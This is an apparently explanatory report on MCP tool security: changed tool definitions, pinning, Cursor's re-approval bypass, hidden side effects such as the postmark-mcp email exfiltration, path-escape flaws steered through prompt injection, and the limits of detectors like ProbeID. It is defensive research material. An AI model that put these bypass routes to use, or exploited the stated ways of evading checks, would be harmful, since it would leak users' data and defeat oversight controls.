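By default, the two MCP kits don't compare a tool with its approved definition. A developer can add that check, so the results may not apply to every application built with the kits. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code fetches an updated list when a change notice arrives, so users don't need to reconnect the server. This evidence is weaker than the results for the kits, because documentation can omit steps that the program takes.

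VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, lets a user save an approval for one tool or for every tool on a server, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Even the narrower approval is tied to the tool's name, so if `read_file` later gains the ability to send what it reads to a web address, the saved approval covers that too.

The optional check in AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, compares tools with their approved versions, a method called pinning. AI SDK's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes one function that fingerprints each tool's description, title and input schema, and another that compares two sets of fingerprints. The developer has to store the approved set, run the comparison each time the application fetches tools, and decide whether to block a changed tool, ask the user or raise an alert. The comparison shows that a tool has changed, but not whether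 it has gained or lost power.

The fingerprint doesn't include behaviour hints, yet the same documentation offers a sample policy that runs a tool without confirmation when the server labels it read-only. If a server added that label after the tool was approved, an application using both pieces of code would stop asking for confirmation, and the fingerprint would stay the same. The rule in *SchemaCaps* would also miss this change, because it applies only when hints become more alarming.

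mcp-scan, a scanner for MCP servers, was an early attempt to make pinning easy. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced it in April 2025, with a feature that hashed tools so that users could detect changed descriptions after approval. In the survey, a tool that gained a parameter but kept its description raised no warning. The developers removed pinning altogether in version 0.4.6, according to Ameur and colleagues. Snyk, a security company, now publishes the scanner as Agent Scan and describes it as a tool for finding agent components and scanning them for threats. A team that adopted mcp-scan in 2025 for its pinning should therefore not assume that the current version still does this.

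### When approval follows a name

In July 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point reported a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server in a project's configuration file before starting it. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) explains that Cursor tied this approval to the name of the server's entry, not to the command stored there. Anyone who could edit the shared file could later replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one on a colleague's machine without asking again.

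According to OpenCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals*, the flaw affected version 1.2.4 and earlier and had a severity score of 7.2. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025, 13 days after the report. Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new approval request, which means Cursor had in effect started to pin the entry.

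The tools behind a pinned entry can still change when a package updates or a remote server's operator revises them. Cursor's fix therefore doesn't show how the editor would respond if a tool's schema were widened.

Mindgard cites Cursor and VS Code as evidence that asking for approval again after a change is practical. VS Code's current documentation describes a more limited safeguard. Servers in a project's configuration file inherit the trust the user gave to the whole folder. For servers from other sources, VS Code can require separate approval and ask again after their configuration changes.

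### Keeping approved definitions with the code

Teams that build agents can handle changed tool definitions during code review, without interrupting users. Software projects commonly keep a *lockfile*, which records the exact versions of the libraries they use. The database company DataStax keeps a similar file for tool definitions in AI Workbench, its application for building agents. According to DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)*, a program called toolprint, which never runs a tool, requests the list of everything a server offers, hashes each definition and saves the hashes in `toolprint.lock`, next to the source code.

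When a developer proposes a change to AI Workbench, an automatic check compares the server's current tool definitions with the lockfile and fails if they differ. If the developer meant to change a tool, they update the lockfile, which shows the code reviewer which definitions changed. If the change was unintended, the team investigates before updating it. The same comparison runs weekly for outside servers that the team has chosen to trust.

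A programmer who approves a change this way is looking at a specific difference, and may be better placed to judge it than a user in the middle of a task. However, the check runs on a schedule and not inside the agent, so an outside server that changed just after a weekly run could offer the new tools for almost seven days before the check failed.

DataStax runs its own server without a login for the test, because the definitions are the same either way. On other servers, the tool list may depend on the caller's permissions, which MCP allows. Teams that pin such a server need to use the same permissions as the agent, and toolprint can send a login token to do this.

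Another method is to copy the definitions into the application. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* presents a program that downloads a server's tool definitions and turns them into code that the developer keeps. The model then receives these copies instead of the server's current definitions. If Desktop Commander's users had worked from copies made at version 0.1.34, their models would not have received `shell` until a developer regenerated the code.

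Copying also lets a developer leave out unwanted tools and narrow the values that a parameter accepts. Vercel reports that the tool definitions from GitHub's MCP server alone take up about 50,000 tokens, so a shorter list also saves money. But the developer has to notice when a copy is out of date, because calls may fail after the server renames a tool or adds a required parameter. The copied tools still run on the original server, and Vercel advises developers to treat the server's responses as untrusted.

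## Do tools do only what their definitions say?

Pinning a tool's definition, or copying it into an application, keeps the definition given to the model from changing. The code behind the definition may still do something else, and MCP has no mechanism for comparing the two.

Two 2026 studies examined the gap between what tools' definitions say and what the tools can do, using large collections of public servers. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) compared tools' definitions with their code. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues) tested whether an attacker could make tools read files outside their intended working area.

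### Comparing a definition with its code

Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool whose description mentions only looking up the weather in a city. The code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had a harmless reason, such as personalising later results, but neither the user nor the model can learn about these extra actions from the definition.

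The researchers call such a mismatch *description-code inconsistency*. Let F stand for a tool's functions, meaning the tasks it performs, and E for its effects on its surroundings, such as changing files or sending data. A tool is inconsistent if

F(definition) ≠ F(code) or E(code) ⊈ E(definition),

where ⊈ means that the first set contains something the second does not. The functions must match exactly, so a tool that does less than its description suggests also counts as inconsistent. With effects, only undisclosed ones count. A description may warn of an effect that never occurs.

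This definition measures how accurate a tool's description is, regardless of how powerful the tool is, so a tool that runs any command on the machine is consistent if its description makes that clear. A mismatch counts whether an attacker caused it or a developer changed the code and forgot to update the description.

Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, four for functions and three for side effects, and illustrate each with a file-search tool. In the table, the tool's description is "Search local files by name" unless the second column gives another. The last column shows whether the mismatch lets a call do more than the description suggests.

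| Subtype | Example | More reach than described? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The code also searches cloud storage | Yes |
| Overclaimed function | The description includes cloud storage, but the code searches only local files | Usually not |
| Misclaimed function | The code deletes the file | Often |
| Ambiguous function | The description is only "Process local files" | Unclear |
| Undeclared resource use | The code first builds an index of the whole disk | Sometimes |
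| Undeclared change of state | The code changes the folder's access permissions | Yes |
| Undeclared data leak | The code uploads the search query to a remote server | Yes |

In the calendar agent, `create_event` would have an undeclared side effect if its description left out the emails to guests.

### Asking a model two opposite questions

To check thousands of tools, Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a program that finds the tools in a server's Python source code and extracts their definitions. For each tool, it then collects the function's code and any functions from the same project that the code calls, up to three levels deep, but it does not follow calls into outside libraries. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions.

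DCIChecker then gives the definition and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two prompts. One asks whether the definition and code are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent, because a model's answer tends to lean towards the way a question is framed. If both answers give the same label, including the same subtype, DCIChecker accepts it. If they differ, a third prompt shows the model both explanations and asks it to decide between them.

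The researchers tested DCIChecker on 400 real tools, 200 that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two researchers checked each tool by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives DCIChecker's precision and its *recall*, the share of the truly inconsistent tools that it found.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only about consistency | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Asking only about inconsistency | 78.8% | 100% |
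| Asking both ways, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Asking only about consistency missed more than half of the problems, and asking only about inconsistency raised many false alarms. General-purpose security scanners found at most about a quarter of the inconsistent tools.

The recall of 97.5 per cent would probably not hold across the whole survey, because half of the sample was flagged tools, while DCIChecker flagged only about one in nine tools in the full survey. Among the 200 sampled tools it had passed, the researchers found five real inconsistencies, or 2.5 per cent. At that rate, the 15,123 tools that passed in the full survey would include about 380 missed cases, and recall would be about 83 per cent. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the survey's total is more likely too low than too high.

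### How many tools do more than described

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93 per cent) from 2,214 servers written in Python. It could not assess 2,170 of the 19,200 because they had no description, and without them the share is 11.2 per cent. Missing descriptions may come from a misunderstanding. The official Python kit can take a tool's description from the function's docstring, so a developer who writes no docstring then publishes a tool without a description.

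About a third of the servers (775) had at least one inconsistent tool, but 183 servers, each with three or more, accounted for 60 per cent of the cases. Inconsistent tools on the same server also tended to share the same subtype, perhaps because their developers reused templates and habits. An auditor who finds one undisclosed side effect therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools for the same fault.

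Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4 per cent of cases. Tools that overclaim mostly waste an agent's time. Another tool in the survey had a misclaimed function, with much the same result: its description was about weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

Undeclared side effects made up 24.8 per cent of the inconsistent tools, or about 470 tools. Undeclared, misclaimed and ambiguous functions together made up the remaining 39.8 per cent, but only some of these let a tool do more than its definition suggests. Between about a quarter and two thirds of the inconsistent tools could therefore do more than their definitions suggested, or between 2.5 and 6.4 per cent of all the tools. These limits are approximate because the researchers counted each tool under one main subtype, although some had several faults.

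A description that claims more than the tool does can be dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. According to its description, one tool required the user's explicit approval before placing an order on a trading exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. Another tool was supposed to convert PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. A third was described as repeating a message, but its reply also included a secret key from the server's settings.

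*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, reports a similar figure for a different measure. It compared the code of 10,240 servers with their README files and other repository documents, and did not count overclaiming. In about 13 per cent of the servers, the documents matched less than 80 per cent of what the code did. One server's documentation described it as read-only access to GitHub, but its code included a function for changing users' information.

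A README is for the person who installs a server, but the model works from the tool definitions. A tool missing from the README can still have an accurate definition, so Li and colleagues' percentage can't confirm the one from DCIChecker.

### Files outside a tool's area

An accurate description can still omit a tool's limits. If a tool "adds files" to a project's history, for example, the description doesn't specify which folders the files may come from. Huang and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker exploits this by steering the path that the model passes to a harmless-looking tool, for instance through prompt injection. They call the flaw *filesystem capability laundering* because the tool's innocent definition hides access that nobody meant to grant.

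Let Reach(*t*) be all the file reads and writes that an attacker can cause by steering the arguments of a tool *t*. Let B(*t*; *d*) be the reads and writes that the tool's definition and its deployment *d* justify. The deployment includes the server's version, its launch settings, the folder it is supposed to work in and the files present at the start. The tool has the flaw if

Reach(*t*) ⊈ B(*t*; *d*).

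The same code can therefore be sound in one deployment and flawed in another. Access to the whole disk is within the boundary of a general file manager that the user has authorised for it, but outside the boundary of a tool for one project.

Servers rarely specify this boundary, so the researchers' program, MCP-FSD, estimates it. The program collects the folders named in the launch settings and finds the parameters in the input schema that accept paths. A language model then drafts a list of permitted locations from the folders, the parameters and the tool's description. Next, the program looks for paths in the source code and adds any that the tool needs to run, such as its library folders. Finally, the program separates locations the tool may change from those it may only read.

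MCP-FSD next places a file of fake credentials outside the estimated boundary and an ordinary file inside it. It runs each tool three times, with a sandbox enforcing the boundary in two of the runs.

| Sandbox | File the call asks for | Result needed to confirm the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The fake credentials | The response contains them |
| On | The ordinary file | The tool works normally |
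| On | The fake credentials | The response does not contain them |

The run without a sandbox shows that the tool can disclose a file from outside the boundary. The ordinary request shows that normal work can be done within the boundary, and the last run shows that enforcing the boundary would have prevented the disclosure.

The researchers catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and could start and classify 4,806. Of these, 787 (16.4 per cent) appeared able to handle files although file handling was not among their categories. This is only a rough signal, because a server that helps an agent remember things may have good reason to save notes to disk, and because a language model both assigned the categories and identified the signs of file access.

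The three runs confirmed 150 cases, each consisting of one tool and its estimated boundary. In 136 of them, the response contained the exact text of the fake credentials. Other evidence, such as a change to a file, confirmed the remaining 14. Dividing the 150 cases by the 787 servers would be meaningless, because each case concerns a tool rather than a server, and MCP-FSD tested only tools whose source code suggested that they might return a file's contents. The study also did not systematically look for unauthorised changes or deletions, or for harmful combinations of tools that are harmless separately.

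### A Git tool that left its repository

Git keeps the history of a project's files in a *repository*. Before saving a new version, the user *stages* files, which copies their current contents into Git's storage. Anthropic's Git server for MCP offers this operation as a tool called `git_add`, which takes the files' paths. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026), versions of the server before 2026.1.14 did not check that these paths were inside the repository.

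An attacker who influenced the agent could therefore have it stage a private file from elsewhere on the machine. If the agent then called the tool that displays staged changes, the model would see the file's contents. OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026) describes another way the file could leak, in which the agent commits it and pushes the commit to an outside server, as programmers routinely do.

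As with Semantic Kernel's upload tool, an auditor could see from the definition that `git_add` accepted paths, but not which paths it accepted. The missing check was hard to spot even in the server's code, because the server passed the paths to GitPython, a library that did not reject paths outside the repository. Git's command-line program does reject them, and the repaired server uses it instead. DCIChecker doesn't follow calls into outside libraries, so it would have found little evidence of the problem.

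Huang and colleagues ran their three tests on the old version. Without a sandbox, staging a file and displaying the changes returned the fake credentials. With the sandbox on, the same steps worked for a file inside the repository and failed for the credentials. The flaw has a medium severity score of 6.4, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) includes a February CISA assessment that lists no exploitation.

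The same server had an earlier flaw in `git_init`, a tool for creating repositories. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) reports that `git_init` could create a repository in any folder the server could access. Once a private folder had become a repository, other tools could stage and display its files without going outside that repository, so a correct check in `git_add` would not have helped. The developers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25. According to OSV, that version still had the flaw in `git_add`, so operators who upgraded to it also needed the later fix.

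A related server, the Filesystem server, restricts an agent to a list of allowed folders. The list recorded what the operator intended, but the server checked paths against it incorrectly. Huang and colleagues explain that it compared only the beginnings of paths, as text. Permission for a folder called `reports` could therefore also cover a neighbouring folder called `reports-private`. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 as the repaired versions, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) rates the flaw as high severity, at 7.3.

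### What a user's approval covers

A client may ask the user to approve a call such as `git_add` before sending it to a server, but approval doesn't limit what the server can do once it receives the call. A local MCP server is a separate program that normally runs with all of the user's permissions, so the operating system lets it open any file the user can open. A careful user might notice a strange path in the approval prompt, but not a faulty check inside the server.

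Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* distinguishes Claude Code's permission modes, which determine whether a tool call runs and whether the user sees a prompt first, from isolation, which restricts what the call can access once it runs. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but it is off by default and covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's guide to the sandbox, local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, even when it is on.

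A user can confine the servers as well by running all of Claude Code in a container, in a virtual machine or under Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The runtime can also wrap a single MCP server. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak data the agent can read. An auditor therefore needs to check whether a sandbox is in use and which folders it leaves readable.

MCP does not supply the missing boundary. Its now deprecated Roots feature didn't either, because MCP's documentation describes the folders a client sent through it as guidance, not access control. According to MCP's *Provide roots*, the request that carried these folders has no replacement.

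An auditor can't treat a tool's definition as an upper limit on the tool's access, as they could with an Android app's permissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of agent skills, points out that Android enforced the permissions that apps declared, so an app couldn't use a permission it had not requested. The typical fault was therefore an app that requested too much. Skills have a field that looks like a list of permissions but restricts nothing, so a skill can reach far more than it lists. MCP tool definitions don't restrict access either.

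### Who decides what was intended

Both studies compare what a tool does with what somebody intended it to do, which developers rarely write down in full. Shi and colleagues treat the tool's definition as the statement of intent and use a language model to interpret it. Huang and colleagues combine the definition with launch settings and code, and also use a language model to draft part of the statement of intent.

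The model's interpretation depended heavily on the prompt. In DCIChecker's test, the two opposite prompts produced different labels for 153 of the 400 tools. The manual check supports most of the final decisions, but members of the research team did the checking. In a separate test with artificial examples, DCIChecker did worst with ambiguous descriptions, catching 26 of 40, compared with at least 38 of 40 for every other subtype. People may also disagree about whether a tool's code goes beyond its description when the description sets no clear limit.

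In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a program predicted prompt-injection risks from MCP tools' descriptions alone. Human evaluators compared the predictions with the source code and judged 24.5 per cent of the predicted risks implausible. The program was better at identifying where a tool's outside data came from, which it got right for 93.7 per cent of the tools. Many descriptions cover only what a tool is for, so the program had to guess at the rest.

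Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the accuracy of their estimated boundaries. If a boundary is too narrow, legitimate access is counted as a flaw, and if it is too wide, real flaws are missed. The three runs can't show whether a boundary is accurate, because MCP-FSD places the fake credentials outside a boundary it drew itself and has the sandbox enforce that same boundary. Suppose a note-taking tool is meant to import notes from anywhere on the disk, but MCP-FSD draws the boundary around the notes folder. All three runs would give the required results, and the study would count an intended function as a flaw.

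The estimate can also err in the other direction. The program adds paths it finds in the source code, so the boundary might include a private file that the developer deliberately wrote into the code. The method is better suited to finding what an attacker can make a tool do than what its developer has hidden in it. DCIChecker looks for hidden behaviour, at least where it appears in the server's own code.

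Some of the 150 cases have stronger support than others. Huang and colleagues regard explicit launch settings, documented working folders and the developer's own path checks as strong evidence of intent, and a tool's name as weak evidence. In 38 cases, the request got past a check the developer had written, so the developer had clearly meant to impose some limit. The researchers selected 13 findings to report to developers, citing evidence in the code or configuration for 11 and relying only on limits implied by the tool's definition for the other two.

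One proposal would have MCP let each tool declare which folders it needs to read or change. The client would show this list to the user before approval, and a sandbox would enforce it. An auditor could compare the declared folders with the tool's purpose instead of estimating the limits of its access, although developers might request more access than they need, as many did with phone apps.

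## Can an update change what a tool does without changing its definition?

The npm package `postmark-mcp` was an MCP server that let agents send mail through Postmark, a commercial email service. In September 2025, an update made it send a hidden copy of every email to an outsider. Unlike the mismatches in the previous section, which existed within a single version of a server, this one appeared in an update to a tool that had worked as described.

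### One added line

Koi, the security company that found the change, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied each outgoing email to an address belonging to the package's developer. According to Koi's timeline, "Nothing else changes" in that version. A client that pinned the tool definitions would therefore have detected no change, and the model would have received the usual confirmation that the email had been sent. Pinning the package itself to version 1.0.15 would have kept the added line out.

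Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own MCP server on npm. The developer copied the code from Postmark's official repository and released it under the same name. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms the version and the method.

The number of people the package affected is less clear. Koi says teams had come to depend on the tool and reports 1,500 downloads a week. But The Hacker News (2025) counts 1,643 downloads in total and reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, which would mean the 15 harmless versions spanned about two days. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day assumes that 300 organisations were using the package, and Koi calls the figure a guess. The developer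 later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from machines that already had it installed.

### The same call on two versions

An update made in good faith can also change what a call does, if the model read the definition from one version of the tool and the call runs on another. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, call this *schema-epoch drift*. They define a schema epoch as a tool definition together with the code and settings that carry out its calls.

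The main example is GitHub's own MCP server. Its `create_repository` tool has an optional `private` parameter. In version 1.3.0, omitting it creates a public repository. SamMorrowDrums (2026), a developer on the project, warned in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that agents could accidentally publish source code this way, and made private the default. GitHub released the change in version 1.4.0 on 17 June 2026. A model that has read the new definition can correctly omit the parameter when the user wants a private repository, but if the call runs on version 1.3.0, the repository will be public.

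A call can reach a different release from the one whose definition the model read, because the application or a gateway chooses which running copy of the server gets the call only after the model has produced it, and sometimes only after a person has approved it. Meanwhile, the operator may be replacing the copies one by one with a new release, or may have gone back to an old release because the new one had a fault. A dropped connection may also reopen to a different copy. MCP's `tools/call` message doesn't identify the definition the model read. The protocol version sent with it refers to MCP, not to the tool's release, so a server running a different release can accept the call as valid.

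Kim and Kang ran two copies of each GitHub version behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests over several machines, which chose among the copies at random. Whenever a call based on 1.4.0's definition reached a 1.3.0 copy, that copy tried to create a public repository. A local recorder captured the requests, so no real repositories were created. The problem disappeared when the load balancer kept each client on the same copy, or when the call explicitly set `private` to true. In a second setup, a gateway kept 1.4.0's definition in its catalogue while the operator rolled every copy back to 1.3.0. All the calls held during the rollback became requests for public repositories.

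Telling the model to set parameters explicitly helps only with those it has been shown. In a test, the model supplied safe values, but nine of the 16 completed calls still ran on a different release from the one whose definition the model had been given.

### Changed and unchanged definitions

Kim and Kang compared neighbouring releases of four servers. For each server, the same call had different effects in the older and newer releases.

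| Server | Releases compared | What the newer release does differently | Did the definition change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP Server | 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 | Creates a private repository if the call omits `private` | Yes |
| Azure MCP Server | 2.0.0-beta.31 and beta.32 | Keeps public network access off if the call omits the setting | Yes |
| Reference Git server | 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18 | Rejects an argument that could previously write a file | No |
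| DBHub | 0.22.2 and 0.22.6 | Refuses a change to the database in read-only mode | No |

A client could have noticed the updates to the GitHub and Azure servers by comparing tool definitions. GitHub's developers changed both the default in the schema and the parameter's description. But to protect a waiting call, the client must repeat the comparison just before sending it. Even then, during a gradual rollout, the client may fetch the definition from one copy of the server and send the call to another.

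The relevant tool definitions were identical in both releases of the Git server and of DBHub, which connects agents to databases, so comparing them would not have revealed the change. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) explains that two of the Git server's tools had passed their arguments to Git without checking them, which let a caller overwrite files. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) dates the public record to 17 December 2025. Kim and Kang sent the same call to both releases of the Git server three times. Each time, the older release wrote a test file and the newer one rejected the call. DBHub's results were equally consistent across five runs.

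Both of these updates were security fixes, so the danger came from running the older release. If an operator rolls back to it because of an unrelated fault, the flaw returns, but the list of tools looks the same.

A call's effect can change even when the tool's definition is the same in both releases and the software has no flaw. In a test with OpenClaw, a model asked for a list of tasks while connected to an empty session. After a reconnection, the same call reached a different session and returned a task from there. Kim and Kang therefore include the session and the server's code and settings among the things that must stay the same between the model's decision and the call's effect.

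### A call that waits for approval

To find out whether a commercial product would let this happen, Kim and Kang built an artificial tool with an optional recipient and tested it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the permission system in Codex. Under the tool's first definition, a call that named no recipient went to a permitted recipient by default. The model made such a call, and while the call was waiting for permission, the server switched to a new version of the tool with a different default recipient and sent the standard notice that its tools had changed.

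Codex kept the original arguments and sent them on. The researchers held 12 calls across four patterns of update, and every call had the new version's effect. In six controls, where the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, the calls had the original effect. In two strict controls, the call stopped without any effect.

Because the researchers designed the tool's default to change at the worst moment, the test shows that the failure can happen in a real product, but not how often it does. It also shows that a change notice doesn't protect a call the model has already made. A person who approved one of the 12 calls would have approved arguments that stayed the same while their meaning changed.

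### Tying a call to a version

Kim and Kang's remedy, *formation-consistent dispatch*, fixes which versions may run a call at the moment the model produces it. It works as follows:

1. The application stores the definitions the model read, along with a signed record of the exact server version and settings behind them. The model doesn't see this record.
2. The application may add one successor version to the record, provided there is evidence that this particular call would stay within its permitted effects there.
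3. When the call is ready to run, a gateway sends it to the original version if that version still accepts calls.
4. If the operator has retired the original version, the gateway may use the recorded successor. It first waits until every call already sent to the original has finished or has a known outcome. A temporary outage is not enough.
5. Just before the call takes effect, a final check confirms that the program and its settings match those the gateway selected.

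Nobody can add versions to the record later. If a reviewer approves a successor after the model has produced the call, the approval applies only to new calls. If a call has no eligible version left, it ends, and the model has to produce a new call.

The evidence for a successor can come from a human reviewer or from a program that analyses the successor's source code. For the second route, let C(*i*) be the effects permitted for call *i*, and let S(*v*, *i*) be the program's estimate of everything version *v* might do with that call. The successor qualifies if

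Actual effects(*v*, *i*) ⊆ S(*v*, *i*) ⊆ C(*i*).

Suppose the model reads version 1.4.0's definition, then asks for a repository called `project-x` and omits `private`. C(*i*) then permits only a private repository of that name. The analysis of 1.3.0 predicts a public one, so 1.3.0 doesn't qualify. If the call explicitly asks for a private repository, 1.3.0 does qualify, so whether a release is acceptable can depend on the call.

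Kim and Kang compared this with simpler policies. They had calls of both kinds approved under version 1.4.0, retired that version so that only 1.3.0 remained, and then repeated each call three times.

| Policy | Calls with `private` set to true | Calls that omit `private` | New approvals needed | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning to 1.4.0 | 0 of 3 completed | 0 of 3 completed | 6 | 0 |
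| Refuse the other release for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Approve the other release for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

In this test, the new method was no safer than exact pinning, since neither led to a public repository, but it let three harmless calls go ahead without a new approval. That matters most to an operator with many calls waiting when a version retires, though an operator with few could simply pin. The test had six calls, half of them chosen because their meaning would change, so its results can't be used to estimate how much work the method would save in ordinary use.

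The extra checks took less than a millisecond on one machine and about ten milliseconds per call on a small cluster. The larger drawback is the number of things that must be trusted. The application must keep its records intact, the gateway must order calls and retirements correctly, and every route to the effect must pass through the final check. The operator must also list every setting and outside service that could change what a call does. The method does not require trust in the software that deploys and routes copies of the server.

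Automatic approval of successors also depends on a hand-written profile of each tool, which describes the code the program can analyse and the effects it should look for. The program checks that its estimate of the tool's effects fits within those permitted, but relies on the profile for the assumption that the estimate is complete. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles worked unchanged for 29. In the other three, all from DBHub, the developers had moved the relevant code, and the program referred those releases to a reviewer.

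An organisation that uses somebody else's remote server will struggle to meet these conditions, because it usually can't inspect the code or install the final check. The method also doesn't check whether the recorded version does what its definitions say. If a model had received its definitions from `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16, the gateway would have ensured that the model's calls ran on that version.

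### Identifying a tool by its answers

ProbeID, the program Chen and colleagues used in their eleven-week study of published servers, needs no source code. When somebody approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test calls that fit its input schema and records the answers, leaving out details such as timestamps that change every time. Before the agent later uses the tool, ProbeID repeats a secretly chosen subset of these calls and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. If they differ too much, it blocks the tool.

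The seven tools that changed despite their version pins changed for several reasons. One of them recommends pages from the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1, the distance between its new and original answers was 0.10 after a day and 0.54 after 22 days. By day 55 it had reached 1.00, where it stayed until the last check on day 77. Two other tools on the same server didn't change. The researchers trace the change to the outside documentation service that the tool queries, but they don't know what changed there.

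Three of the other tools report the weather, so their answers should change. The last three changed after a reinstall because the version pins didn't cover an input-checking library, and the wording of its error messages had changed. None of the seven changes is evidence of an attack. The researchers also discarded an apparent change in a file tool, which came from a renamed folder on their own machine.

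### Why a few test calls give weak assurance

A tool's answers may vary a little by chance, so ProbeID has to allow for some difference. When it checks a single server, it refuses the tool if the average difference is greater than

*s* + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*),

where *m* is the number of test calls, *s* is the difference between two sets of answers recorded at approval, and δ is the accepted risk of error, here 5 per cent. The fewer the test calls, the larger the allowance. The table applies the formula to a tool that always gives the same answers, with each test answer counted simply as the same or different. Its last column gives the results of an experiment in which the researchers replaced eight tools with altered versions.

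| Test calls | Different answers needed for a refusal | Altered tools accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal impossible | Not tested |
| 8 | 4 | 15.4% |
| 32 | 8 | 0.6% |
| 64 | 11 | 0% |

These altered tools were fairly easy to catch. For instance, 65 to 88 per cent of the altered unit converters' test answers were different.

Chen and colleagues applied the rule to their day-77 data from the published servers, with at most 32 test calls per tool. Because of the allowance, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had only one recorded test call each, so no answer could have led to a refusal. The fourth had varied so much at the start that it could not have reached its threshold either.

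A small set of test calls may also miss the change. If an update alters the answers to a share φ of possible inputs, the probability that *m* random test calls all miss it is (1 − φ)^*m*. For a change that affects 15 per cent of inputs, eight calls miss it 27 per cent of the time. In a live trial with an addition tool whose answers were altered for 15 per cent of inputs, eight random calls exposed the altered copy in 73 per cent of attempts, as the formula predicts.

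More test calls don't help if none of them can trigger the altered behaviour. Chen and colleagues replaced four servers with copies that kept the same definitions but gave some wrong answers, then had an agent use them to attempt 16 benchmark tasks. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 calls they could check returned a wrong value, and 15 tasks received at least one. With ProbeID making up to 512 test calls per check, these figures fell to 20 of 1,159 calls and nine tasks. ProbeID refused 102 calls in that test and none when the servers were genuine.

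All 20 remaining wrong values came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a stored matrix, but ProbeID's test calls referred to matrices that did not exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The other converts several measurements at once. ProbeID could generate only seven different test calls for it, and none used a conversion that the researchers had altered. Both altered tools passed no matter how many test calls ProbeID was allowed.

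The benchmark recorded every task as successful whether or not the wrong values were present, so an operator who checked only task completion would have missed them.

Small changes are hard to detect even when the test calls reach them. In a second study, ProbeID used all its recorded calls but still accepted 14 of 22 tools that had been altered to behave differently on one input in twenty. The researchers then devised stricter statistical tests, which rejected every altered tool whose recorded answers differed from the original's by more than the original's normal variation. One of these tests also rejected every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers, so someone would have to review the new answers and, if they were acceptable, record them as the new reference. If the reference itself comes from a compromised tool, ProbeID will accept the compromised behaviour.

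ProbeID compares only answers, so it would probably have missed the change to `postmark-mcp`, which copied emails without affecting what the agent received. Repeated test calls to an email tool would also send real messages unless they ran in a sandbox. The method also doesn't cover a server that can recognise the test calls and gives honest answers only to those.

*MCPShield* (2026) describes a defence that also watches for side effects such as file writes and connections to new addresses. It asks a language model to score a server's drift from 1 to 5 and tells it not to treat change alone as malicious. This defence might still have missed `postmark-mcp`, which sent its hidden copy by adding a recipient to an email the user had asked the agent to send.

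## How do organisations take inventory of what an agent can reach?

An organisation can pin or test a tool only if it knows that one of its agents uses it, and many organisations can't even list their agents. TechInformed reports that 82 per cent of enterprises surveyed by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had AI agents they hadn't known about. Token Security, which sells security software, commissioned the survey, published in April 2026. The figure doesn't measure how many enterprises keep an inventory, because an enterprise can report an unknown agent only after finding it, and those that search most carefully may find the most.

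### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) was written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, including CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States. They recommend a trusted registry that gives each agent its own cryptographic identity and an approved role. The organisation should periodically compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, and refuse access to any agent not listed. It should also keep a registry of outside components and an allowlist of tools and versions that are regularly verified as secure.

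Refusing access to unregistered agents helps keep the registry complete, because they stop working until their owners register them. This fails if an agent uses an employee's login, since other systems can't tell it apart from the employee.

The agencies also want the organisation to limit and monitor each agent's permissions. Their examples of overly broad permissions include a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the user who asked. The calendar agent described earlier had the same fault.

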